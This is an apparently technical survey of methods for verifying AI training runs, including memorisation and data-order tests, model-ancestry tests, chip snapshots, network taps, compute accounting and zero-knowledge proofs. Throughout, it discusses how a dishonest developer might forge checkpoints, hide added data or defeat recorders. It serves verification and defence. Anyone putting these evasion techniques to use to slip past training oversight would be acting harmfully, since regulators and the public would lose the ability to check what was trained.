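For the statistical tests, the Verifier has to compute losses on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the training data: the segment's documents at two checkpoints, some held-out documents, and some documents from the rest of the run. Computing a loss takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train on the same text, so the tests take 4 × 1 per cent ÷ 3, or about 1.3 per cent, of the computation used in the original training. Each replay the Verifier runs adds to this.

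### What the experiments caught

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on the GPT-2 run described earlier and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. In the GPT-2 run, average memorisation of a segment peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded slowly. The effect was clearer in larger models. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and nearly vanished in the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model. In the largest Pythia model, it was still visible in the last checkpoints, even with a sample of 0.1 per cent.

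They then simulated several ways of cheating. In the first, the transcript switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint, which would let a Prover hide whatever the second run had learned before the switch. A jump in the weights at that point exposed the cheating. The memorisation scores also revealed the switch, because the later checkpoints showed no lingering memorisation of the data from before it.

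A more careful cheat could fill the gap with invented checkpoints, each a weighted average of the real ones on either side. Choi and colleagues did this from the fifth checkpoint of a run to its end, and spaced the averages so that the held-out loss looked normal. But the invented checkpoints had not been trained on the declared data, so they lacked the usual jumps, and a 1 per cent sample was enough to show this. A Prover could try to fix this by briefly training each invented checkpoint on the right segment, but that would move the weights further and might reveal the forgery.

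For GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models, the test for skipped data distinguished honest segments from ones in which the Prover had left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the documents. For the smallest Pythia model, the test's upper limit on the share of data skipped was too loose to be useful. For the largest, the test still worked with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, when the estimated limit for an honest run was about 5 per cent.

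Undeclared data was harder to find. Choi and colleagues added extra text to a single segment, either 50 per cent more from the same source or 5 per cent more from the code-sharing site GitHub. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, because the Verifier can only test documents it knows about. The weights did move noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and replay confirmed the discrepancy. A Prover could hide the extra movement by skipping as much declared data as it adds, or possibly by secretly lowering the learning rate. Memorisation tests might reveal the skipped data, but only replay can directly show that undeclared data was added.

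### Limits of the protocol

Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristics and do not claim to have proved them secure. Because the protocol can miss small additions of data, it cannot rule out a copyright violation. It also misses small direct changes to the weights. Exact replay, which was not generally available in 2023, would reveal such changes, but only in the segments that the Verifier replays. The experiments covered only language models trained for one or two passes over their data, and the tests may need adapting for image models, which are often trained on the same pictures many times.

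The seed rule does not work for reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist when training starts. It also does not work for methods that train several models together and use one model's output as data for another, for the same reason.

Replay requires hardware similar to the Prover's, which may be rare or secret. Choi and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could instead ask the Prover to repeat a segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often. The Verifier would apply the same tests to the new checkpoints, and repeat the process on smaller and smaller segments until it could replay one itself.

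Liu and Sharma compared their own system with Choi and colleagues' tests and confirmed that those tests do not reliably detect added data. Their system does more of its work during training. At every step, a program records a hash of the data and a compact summary of the weights, and it replays about 1 per cent of the steps, chosen at random. The summary at the end of one step has to match the summary at the start of the next, so the Prover cannot add an unrecorded step. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, the system almost always detected added, omitted and swapped data at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

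Those tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. If a Prover falsified the data in a single step, the program would have only about a 1 per cent chance of replaying that step. The program also runs on the Prover's own computers, so Liu and Sharma have to assume that the Prover cannot alter or imitate it.

### Reading training order from a finished model

All these tests need a transcript with checkpoints. Newer methods look for traces of training in the finished model, so a Verifier may be able to use these methods even if the developer kept no checkpoints or refuses to share them.

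The most informative trace is the order of the data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier writing shows faintly beneath later writing. A model tends to predict recently seen documents slightly better than older ones. The researchers therefore score how well the model predicts each document in a random sample of the training data, and calculate how the scores correlate with the documents' positions in the training order. To allow for documents that are easy for any model, they subtract an unrelated model's score on each document, which reduces the number of queries needed about tenfold.

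The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough documents it becomes unmistakable. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can match the order only by luck, and the researchers can calculate the exact probability of a match at least that close, called the p-value. They tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. Most of the fine-tuned models that escaped detection had become much worse at predicting text.

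The method also revealed an almost certain error in the documentation of a well-known model that researchers had been using to study how training works. According to EleutherAI's documentation, this Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. But its predictions correlated with the order of the data in the version that included duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and not with the order in the version without them.

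Traces of the data order can survive long further training. An OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens. The test also works through an ordinary commercial interface, but it takes many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. They also have methods that use only text the model has written, but these need either several hundred thousand tokens or repeated retraining of the last part of the run.

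To use this test against a dishonest Prover, a Verifier needs to know that the training order is genuine. A Prover could take any set of documents, sort them by how well the finished model predicts them, and present the result as the training order. The correlation would then be strong but would not be evidence that the model was trained on those documents in that order. Deriving the seed from the data prevents this, as does committing to a random order before training.

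*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports a related trace inside the model. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on several datasets in turn, each about different people or things. When they later asked the model about these people or things, its internal activity was ordered by how recently each had appeared in training. The order persisted through further training on mixed data. A Verifier with access to the weights might be able to use this trace, but the experiments involved fine-tuning in a known order and no Prover trying to hide something.

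### Testing a model's ancestry

The starting weights also leave traces. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found that they could tell models trained on identical data apart by their text, even when only the random seed differed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint from the initial weights that is still detectable after training on about 10 billion tokens, with p-values below 0.01. A Verifier could use this fingerprint to check whether a finished model started from the seed that the Prover committed to, though 10 billion tokens is a small fraction of a modern pretraining run.

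A Prover may also claim to have started from random weights when it started from somebody else's model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this from the weights of the two models. Because hidden units are interchangeable, as described above, unit 17 of one model has no special relationship with unit 17 of another if the two had separate random starts. Fine-tuning changes the units gradually and leaves them in their places. The test therefore pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If most units are paired with the unit of the same number, the models share an ancestor.

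The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, including one with a mathematics model that had trained on 750 billion tokens after splitting off from Meta's Llama 2. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2.

A cheat can defeat this version by shuffling the units, which does not affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues' second test still works after such shuffling. Many language models have layers in which every unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way to keep the model working. The test matches one model's units to the other's twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It gave no sign of a relationship for the 141 unrelated pairs and still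 detected related models after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and showed which layers Meta had probably reused from Llama 3.1 8B in two smaller models. Unlike the first test, it has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms.

Zhu and colleagues' test cannot distinguish a model descended from another from two models that both descend from a third. It also counts two models as independent if one learned from the other's answers but started from its own random weights, so it would not reveal that a developer had copied a competitor's abilities in this way. The Verifier also needs the weights of both models, so it can check whether a new model derives from Llama, but not whether it derives from a model that the Prover has never shown anyone.

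## Tying the record to the machines that did the training

The tests so far all start from a model or transcript that the Prover chooses to show. They cannot reveal a second model trained in secret, and they can miss steps left out of a declared run. To look for undeclared training, the Verifier needs evidence from the computers. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which makes it harder to hide than a file.

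### Snapshots on the chip

Shavit proposes that AI chips keep traces of what they compute. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split the weights among many chips. After every training step, each chip holds an up-to-date portion of the model, called a shard. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would do the following:

1. Pause the computation and copy the shard to the Prover's own storage.
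2. Compute a hash of the shard.
3. Save the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the Verifier trusts.

The moments have to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

Later, an inspector reads the hashes. For each one, the Prover must produce the matching shard and the transcript of a training run that leads to it. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so the transcript of an unrelated run has practically no chance of fitting. The Prover must keep transcripts even for small runs, because a single shard does not show how large the run was. Shavit would also require every run to start from weights generated from a short seed. Otherwise the Prover could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before.

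The Verifier has to trust the firmware, and therefore the chipmaker that signs it. Shavit accepts that a determined owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but most ways of doing so leave physical damage. An inspector therefore checks the chip for tampering and confirms that its serial number is the one the Verifier picked. If the Prover doesn't want inspectors in its data centre, it can send the chips to a neutral site. Inspections offer less protection against a government that controls its own chipmaker, since the chipmaker could add a hidden way to turn off the logging.

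Another difficulty is that different programs keep the weights in different parts of the chip's memory. Shavit suggests saving the running code with each snapshot so that the Verifier can later work out where the weights were.

### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier needs to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. In Shavit's main example, the world has ten million AI chips that each perform 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The Verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations, about thirty times what GPT-3 needed, within 30 days of its end. In rounded figures, the calculation goes like this:

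1. The run needs about 38,600 chip-days. Over 30 days it occupies about 1,290 chips, or one in 7,800.
2. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that a chip takes at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 per cent.
3. One random inspection therefore has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of finding evidence.
4. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the Verifier needs about 19,000 inspections every 30 days, or 230,000 a year.

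Shavit estimates that 232,000 chips would need checking each year. He assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central place, so the work would take about 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Spreading the run over more time and fewer chips hardly helps the Prover, because the Verifier gets more chances to inspect each chip. The example treats all the world's chips as one pool because several companies could each contribute a few chips to a joint run. Snapshots taken before a run reaches the limit don't show a violation, so the 90 per cent figure applies only to runs at least twice the limit. The Verifier can compensate by halving the limit it uses in the calculation.

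The number of inspections depends on how large the forbidden run is compared with the world's total computing power. For ten million H100 chips, which are a third as fast as those in the example, Shavit calculates 77,200 inspections a year for a run of about 10²⁵ operations, but only 58 for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁸. The method therefore works best for the largest runs. If the limit stays fixed while the world builds more and faster chips, the number of inspections grows in proportion. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, so the stock has probably passed ten million by now.

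### Chips that take no snapshots

These figures assume that every chip logs its work. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments may be unable to upgrade the chips that lack them, or even find them. Some could be permanently attached to a processor that has the missing features. The rest, together with ordinary gaming chips, limit how small a training run the system can detect.

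Other chips would be deliberately exempt. Scientists use the same hardware for climate models and similar work, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell such work from training. He would also like to spare teaching and small research projects the overhead. The Verifier could then conclude only that no forbidden run took place on the chips it was allowed to monitor. If a country with a million H100s exempted 5 per cent of them, a secret run using the exempt chips at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed could complete 10²⁵ operations in under six days.

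### Recording every step

A snapshot every ten days can easily miss a brief change to a run. Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system from the previous section, instead records every training step.

The records form a chain that begins with hashes of the starting weights, the optimiser state and the training program, plus a random number that the recording program generates for this run only. Every later record includes a hash of the one before, so altering or removing a record breaks the chain from that point on. The recording program signs each record with a new key, which it derives from the previous key using a function that is impractical to reverse. Someone who steals the current key therefore cannot use it to rewrite earlier records.

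The program records a hash of each batch of data and a separate hash of every short passage in it. A Verifier can check for a particular text by hashing its passages and searching the chain for those hashes. If none match, the text was not in the recorded data, at least not in the same words. A Prover might try to hide data inside the training program, so the system also measures the program's size.

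Storing the weights at every step would take far too much time and space. Instead, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. They prove that if a row of 1,000 weights is reduced to 10 numbers, any change that leaves all 10 numbers the same must alter at least 11 of the weights. Someone trying to cheat without changing the sketch therefore has to alter more weights, which a spot check is more likely to hit.

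The program spot-checks steps by replaying them. After recording a step's result, it uses the records so far to generate a random number that decides whether to replay the step, so the Prover cannot know whether the step will be replayed before committing to the result. The Verifier registers only one attempt for each run's number and rejects aborted runs, which is meant to stop the Prover from starting over until no false step is picked. In a replay, the program repeats the step and compares the sketch, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.

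Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The overhead given earlier, at most 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory, was for the largest model on two GPUs, with 1 per cent of the steps replayed. The system performs best when GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data, because it can do some of its copying during the exchanges. That might favour large clusters, but a frontier run uses thousands of GPUs, far more than the two used for this measurement.

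The mathematical guarantee is weak against a Prover who designs a change to fit the sketch. If the change affects one weight in a thousand, comparing a single weight will find it in only one replay in a thousand. For this case, Liu and Sharma rely on an experiment. They took an honestly trained model with 100 million weights and tried to change its answers to chosen texts without changing the sketch or its behaviour on other texts. The sketch detected every altered model they report, but a more inventive attacker might do better.

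### Protecting the recorder

A more serious weakness is that the recorder runs on the Prover's own computers. In their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume that a cryptographic proof shows the recorder ran correctly. To make the system fast enough to use, they replaced this proof with an obfuscated program, whose code is scrambled so that even someone with a copy cannot extract its keys or see how to alter it. They call it an engineering assumption that the Prover cannot imitate, copy or modify this code.

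If the assumption is wrong, the record is worthless, because a Prover with the keys could sign a flawless history of training that never happened, including the replays. Part of the recorder also runs in the same Python interpreter as the Prover's training code, so that code could try to modify the recorder. The system checks for such changes whenever it calls its own functions, but Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort" and do not claim it can contain every hostile program.

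This may be good enough for their public leaderboard of research models, where a cheat gains only a better ranking. But an intelligence service could take the program apart on its own machines, with nobody watching, and would need to succeed only once. Even an unbreakable recorder would record only the runs for which the Prover switched it on. The Verifier also has to inspect the starting weights, because they could contain the results of earlier, unrecorded training.

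### Secure processors

The keys are harder to steal if they are stored inside a chip. A processor with secure boot starts only with approved system software and holds a private key that its owner cannot read. It can hash the program it is running and sign the hash, which is called attestation. A remote Verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of a program it has already inspected. The enclave in AFTUNE, described earlier, works this way.

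In training, the signed certificate would link the finished weights to the code and data that produced them. Baker and colleagues note that a limited open-source version, AICert from the French company Mithril Security, has existed since 2023. A Prover could still throw away the certificate for a forbidden run, so they suggest permanent secure boot, which would stop a chip from working unless it makes a record. They also consider chips that slow down unless they receive regular licences, which the Verifier would issue after seeing acceptable certificates. Without licences, such chips would be of little use even in a secret data centre, but whoever issues the licences could also disable another country's computers.

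The Verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and the chip has to withstand an owner who can do anything to it. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. Some products have improved. People used to break the secure boot of new iPhones regularly, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones with software several years old. But manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the circuits of a chip they have already sold. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

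### Network taps

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), assumes that rival states will never trust each other's complex chips. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip just by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon. They added no circuits, and even an electron microscope would have had trouble finding the change. Cankaya would instead watch the cables:

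1. A device on the cable to a group of AI servers hashes all the data that passes, without interpreting it.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the Prover and the Verifier see the same signal. The Prover recomputes the hashes to make sure that the device sends out nothing else.
3. The Prover stores the data. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes, and the Prover has to enter the matching data into an isolated set of computers in the data centre.
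4. These computers repeat the work and check that the data coming out of the servers follows from the data that went in.

A secret training run would need to bring data in and send weights out, creating traffic that the Prover cannot explain. Both sides have to trust only simple parts that they can inspect, such as the splitter, which is made of fused glass fibres. Each side provides its own processors for everything else. The system also needs guards, and defences against a Prover who bypasses the tap by sending signals by radio or along the power lines.

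The draft's online version also describes a way to check that servers are not holding hidden data. The Verifier fills their memory with random numbers and then asks for some of them back. A server can read its own memory in 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds but needs 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from another server, so a late answer suggests that something else is using the space. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

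The system is easier to use for inference (running a finished model) than for training. A few hundred chips can answer users' questions on their own, and only modest traffic passes through the tap. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, so either the monitored group must include the whole cluster or the taps must go on the cluster's internal network. Traffic there is so heavy that the taps could probably record only random samples, and engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work at such speeds.

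One commenter on the draft objected that replay requires every part of the software to be deterministic, that any update could break that determinism, and that the burden would drive developers to unmonitored computers. Cankaya replied that inference software normally gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that in tests only atomic additions in an unpredictable order caused true randomness. The commenter conceded this for inference but thought training was different, because each step depends on the state left by the one before, and saw no easy way to check a sample.

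A verifier can restart training from any saved checkpoint, and deterministic pretraining now adds little overhead on a fixed set of chips. But exact replay has not yet been demonstrated on the largest clusters, and reinforcement learning needs detailed logs. Cankaya suggests starting with verifying inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

Commenters also worried that the draft's AI "inspector agents", which judge whether a piece of work was allowed, could flag so much innocent work that the Verifier stops taking their alarms seriously. A Prover could then keep its violations small enough to be mistaken for false alarms. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and wants the parties to test the system and agree in advance on how to investigate. The replies to commenters add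 nothing on this. The objection is strongest for rules about what a model may be used for, because these require judgement. An exact replay of a training step should rarely fail by accident, so rules about training data or the amount of computing would cause fewer such disputes.

### Accounting for chip time

A chip that is busy with declared work cannot be training a secret model at the same time. Baker and colleagues use this fact in what they call compute accounting. The Verifier measures how many hours the chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the servers, and compares the total with the time that the declared work should have taken:

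chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a program achieves. Chips lose the rest partly to waiting for data. Large training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent.

Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, are active for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The Prover declares a run of 10²⁵ operations and claims 40 per cent utilisation. The run would then account for 6.9 million chip-hours, nearly all of the total. But if the Prover really achieved 50 per cent, the run needed only 5.6 million. The remaining 1.6 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret run almost 30 per cent as large as the declared one.

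The Verifier can avoid being fooled by assuming 50 per cent from the start. But an honest Prover who managed only 40 per cent could not then explain 23 per cent of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such Provers make their software more efficient.

The Verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. This is complicated because the energy needed per operation varies with the type of work and the cooling. Training programs also often recompute intermediate results to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the declared run seems to need. Alternatively, the Verifier could compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work produces on its own chips. A Prover might be able to finish the work faster while imitating the pattern, and Baker and colleagues recommend studying whether this is possible.

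Accounting can limit the size of secret runs but cannot rule them out. If 5 per cent of the time on 100,000 such chips remained unexplained, the Prover could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in secret in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, six times as many as the run in Shavit's example. The limit also becomes less useful over time, as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

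### Six layers and the hidden data centre

Since each method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six of them, which they call layers. They design each layer so that it could verify an agreement on its own.

| Layer | Evidence | Whom or what the Verifier must trust | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of code and data | The chips' designers and manufacturers | Flaws that nobody can repair after sale |
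| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The taps and their installation | Encrypted or unmonitored connections |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus replays of declared work | The sensors and the computers that analyse the readings | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Staff who know enough and are willing to talk | Small, loyal teams |
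| Interviews | Answers from staff | The interviewers' ability to notice contradictions | Good liars |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and hacking | The Verifier's own agencies | Findings that other countries cannot check |

In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a Prover could get around the three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. The other three layers need little new technology. To protect whistleblowers, for example, an agreement could require many employees to visit an office run by the Verifier from time to time, so that no single visit would attract attention. Officials there could show them some of their employer's declarations and ask whether these were true. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, any of whom might notice that a training run was missing from the declarations.

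Taps and meters are useless in a data centre that the Verifier doesn't know about. When a commenter raised this, Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but called it more political than technical and left it outside the draft. Shavit would track chips from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the kind needed for efficient training. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory, enter each one in an international register of owners, and later make random checks that the chips were still in their registered locations. Satellite images and suppliers' records could help reveal unregistered data centres.

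Chips sold before the register began would still be a problem, though Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of them. They judge a verification system by its weakest part, because a Prover will cheat wherever detection is least likely. Better taps in the declared data centres would do little to stop a government that had enough unregistered chips to train its model elsewhere.

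## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replaying a stretch of training requires the Prover to give the data and weights to the Verifier or to a machine that both sides trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover would instead publish commitments to its dataset and finished weights, along with a proof that anyone can check. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) describe a proof that the Prover holds a dataset and a model matching the commitments, and that a stated algorithm trained the model on that dataset. The Verifier learns nothing else about the data or weights. In their scheme it does learn the architecture, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, because these are part of the algorithm.

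Such a proof can also cover every step. Replaying a random sample of steps will probably miss a single false one among 100,000, but a proof of the whole run will fail verification if any step is false, except with negligible probability.

### One gradient step

A model with a single weight w might predict y as wx. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (wx − y) · x. With w = 2, x = 1.25 and y = 1.5, the prediction is 2.5, the error is 1 and the gradient is 1.25. At a learning rate η of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 1.875.

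Most proof systems work only with whole numbers (strictly, with remainders after division by a large prime). The Prover therefore writes everything in hundredths, so that w becomes 200 and x becomes 125. The step then turns into five equations, called constraints:

| Quantity | Constraint | With the numbers filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction p | w · x = 100p + r₁ | 200 × 125 = 100 × 250 + 0 |
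| Error e | e = p − y | 100 = 250 − 150 |
| Gradient g | e · x = 100g + r₂ | 100 × 125 = 100 × 125 + 0 |
| Size of the step u | η · g = 100u + r₃ | 10 × 125 = 100 × 12 + 50 |
| New weight w′ | w′ = w − u | 188 = 200 − 12 |

Multiplying two numbers in hundredths gives a result in ten-thousandths, so the Prover has to divide by 100 and drop the remainder. This is why the new weight is 1.88 instead of 1.875. The Prover must also show that each remainder lies between 0 and 99. Otherwise it could claim any prediction and choose r₁ to make up the difference. A lookup argument checks the range by proving that a secret number appears in a public table, here the numbers from 0 to 99. Larger tables handle functions that are not made of additions and multiplications, such as exponentials.

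The learning rate and the form of the equations are public. The Prover publishes commitments to x, y, w, w′ and the intermediate values. It mixes a random number into each commitment because, with an ordinary hash, the Verifier could discover such small numbers by hashing every candidate until one matched.

The Verifier cannot see the numbers in the equations, so it checks them by picking a random multiplier for each equation. The Prover multiplies each equation's error (its left side minus its right) by that multiplier, adds up the results, and proves that the total is zero. The total is always zero if every equation holds and almost certainly nonzero if any fails, because a typical system has about 2²⁵⁴ possible multipliers. A procedure called sumcheck makes this practical for large models. In each round the Verifier sends a random number that halves the number of terms, so a sum with a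 billion terms shrinks to a single value in about 30 rounds. The Prover then shows that this value agrees with the commitments. In practice the Prover derives the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the two don't need to interact live.

For the next step, the Prover starts from the commitment to w′ and proves the move to w″ in the same way. Checking these proofs one at a time would take longer for longer runs. With recursion, each proof after the first also proves that a valid proof exists for the previous step, so the Verifier needs only the last one.

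### From regression to language models

The early systems are now mainly of historical interest. Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 262,144 records with 1,024 numbers each. The training took about one second and the proof about 70 minutes. Rounding was a large part of the difficulty, and to handle it they used a technique in which the Prover simulates several parties computing on scrambled shares of the data, then reveals the records of a few parties that the Verifier picks.

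Proofs of training for neural networks soon followed. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs in under a second per step for a network with eight layers and 10 million weights, using GPUs and a compressed proof across examples, layers and steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that took 22 minutes per step for an image network of about the same size. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take about four years. But Kaizen's proofs are recursive, so the final proof is 1.36 MB and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training run.

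Work on zero-knowledge proofs of training reached language models in 2025, but only for fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single steps of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small matrices added beside the original weights, which stay fixed. The largest model had 13 billion weights. Each step used only one example and took nine minutes to compute commitments, then about four minutes to prove. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take about three months on the single GPU used.

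| Work | What the Prover trained | Proving time | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Regression with about 1,000 weights | 70 minutes for the run | Under 350 MB | 27 seconds |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image network with 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB for the run | 0.1 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | Small matrices added to a model with 13 billion weights | 13 minutes per step, with commitments | 233 MB of commitments per step | 3.7 seconds per step |
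| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small matrices added to language models | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4 to 6 MB for the run | Under 0.2 seconds |

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding this overhead by proving only that a finished model lies close to the best possible one for the committed data. This suits simple models with a single best solution.

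In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every gradient calculation for a large language model. In their scheme, the Prover commits to the weights, the Verifier then chooses some test texts, and the Prover proves how well the model predicts them. They estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, by adding up separate timings of the main operations on made-up numbers. Although they call this a proof of training, it doesn't show how the weights were produced. A regulator could use it to test a secret model for a particular ability, but not to check what the developer trained it on.

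### Proofs about the data

A proof that covers the choice of training data can also cover rules about that data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the Prover commits to a manifest, which lists the data's source, licence and preprocessing. The proof then covers counters that limit how much of each kind of data the Prover uses in one pass. For example, the Verifier can learn that the Prover obeyed a 10 per cent limit on data from news sites without learning which articles it used. The Prover can also keep secret which examples it selected for each batch.

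The paper reports no violations of the limits in its experiments. Simplifying the arithmetic for the proof raised the models' perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2 to 3 per cent. These figures are the most encouraging so far, but the paper's long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing are a reason to treat the figures with some caution.

### A design for frontier pretraining

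None of this comes close to pretraining a leading model. Shavit thought such proofs could not handle long runs on models with billions of weights, and Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that these judgements apply to the usual approach, which converts the whole computation to whole numbers and proves all of it. Their alternative uses ordinary training, and proves only selected parts:

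1. Before training, the Prover publishes one hash that covers a private specification of the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. The Verifier commits to a secret random seed of its own.
2. The Verifier picks examples from the dataset at random. The Prover trains on them for one step and proves that this step followed the specification.
3. During the real run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. Taps on the network cables hash the traffic between machines. The Prover links the hashes into a chain.
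4. The Verifier signs the end of the chain and only then reveals its seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
5. The Prover reruns the chosen steps on its own GPUs and gives the results to a checking program. The program confirms that they match the earlier hashes and recalculates the selected numbers.

The checking program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly without revealing its inputs. The Verifier receives a proof of about 200 KB. The Verifier learns only rough facts about the architecture, such as the number of layers, whereas in the scheme of Garg and colleagues it learns the architecture itself.

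#### How much the samples catch

Within a chosen matrix multiplication, the program recalculates 4,605 entries. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are false, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling the steps is a much weaker check. If 1 per cent of all steps are false and the Verifier checks 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every false one is about four in 100,000. Like ordinary spot checks, the design would probably miss a single false step, so it lacks the complete coverage that Kaizen offers.

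The method works best for verifying limits on computing power. Each proof can carry a running total of operations and show that it remains below a declared maximum, such as the threshold of about 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act. To exceed the limit secretly, a Prover would have to use a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. A larger model would not match the commitments, and the taps would count the extra steps. If the Prover trained on twice the declared data, half the steps would use examples outside the committed dataset, so seven random checks would detect this with 99 per cent probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking such a limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

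#### The price of real arithmetic

The design checks the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, including the rounding. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, all whole numbers, and expresses the rounding rules as constraints. For functions of a single 16-bit number, a table covering all 65,536 possible inputs is enough.

Rounding rules out the best-known shortcut for checking a matrix product C = AB. Normally the Verifier can pick a random list of numbers v and test whether A(Bv) equals Cv, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. But the two sides add numbers in different orders, so with rounding they differ even when C is correct. The program instead has to recalculate individual entries of C, at an estimated 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. These recalculations account for more than 99 per cent of the proving work.

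Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost of proofs for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, assuming that training cost $100 million. Proving one full step, with sampling inside it, would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. They suggest proving ten full steps and running 10,600 smaller checks, which would cost $326,000 in total, or about a third of 1 per cent of the training budget. Deterministic arithmetic and hashing would add another 2 to 10 per cent.

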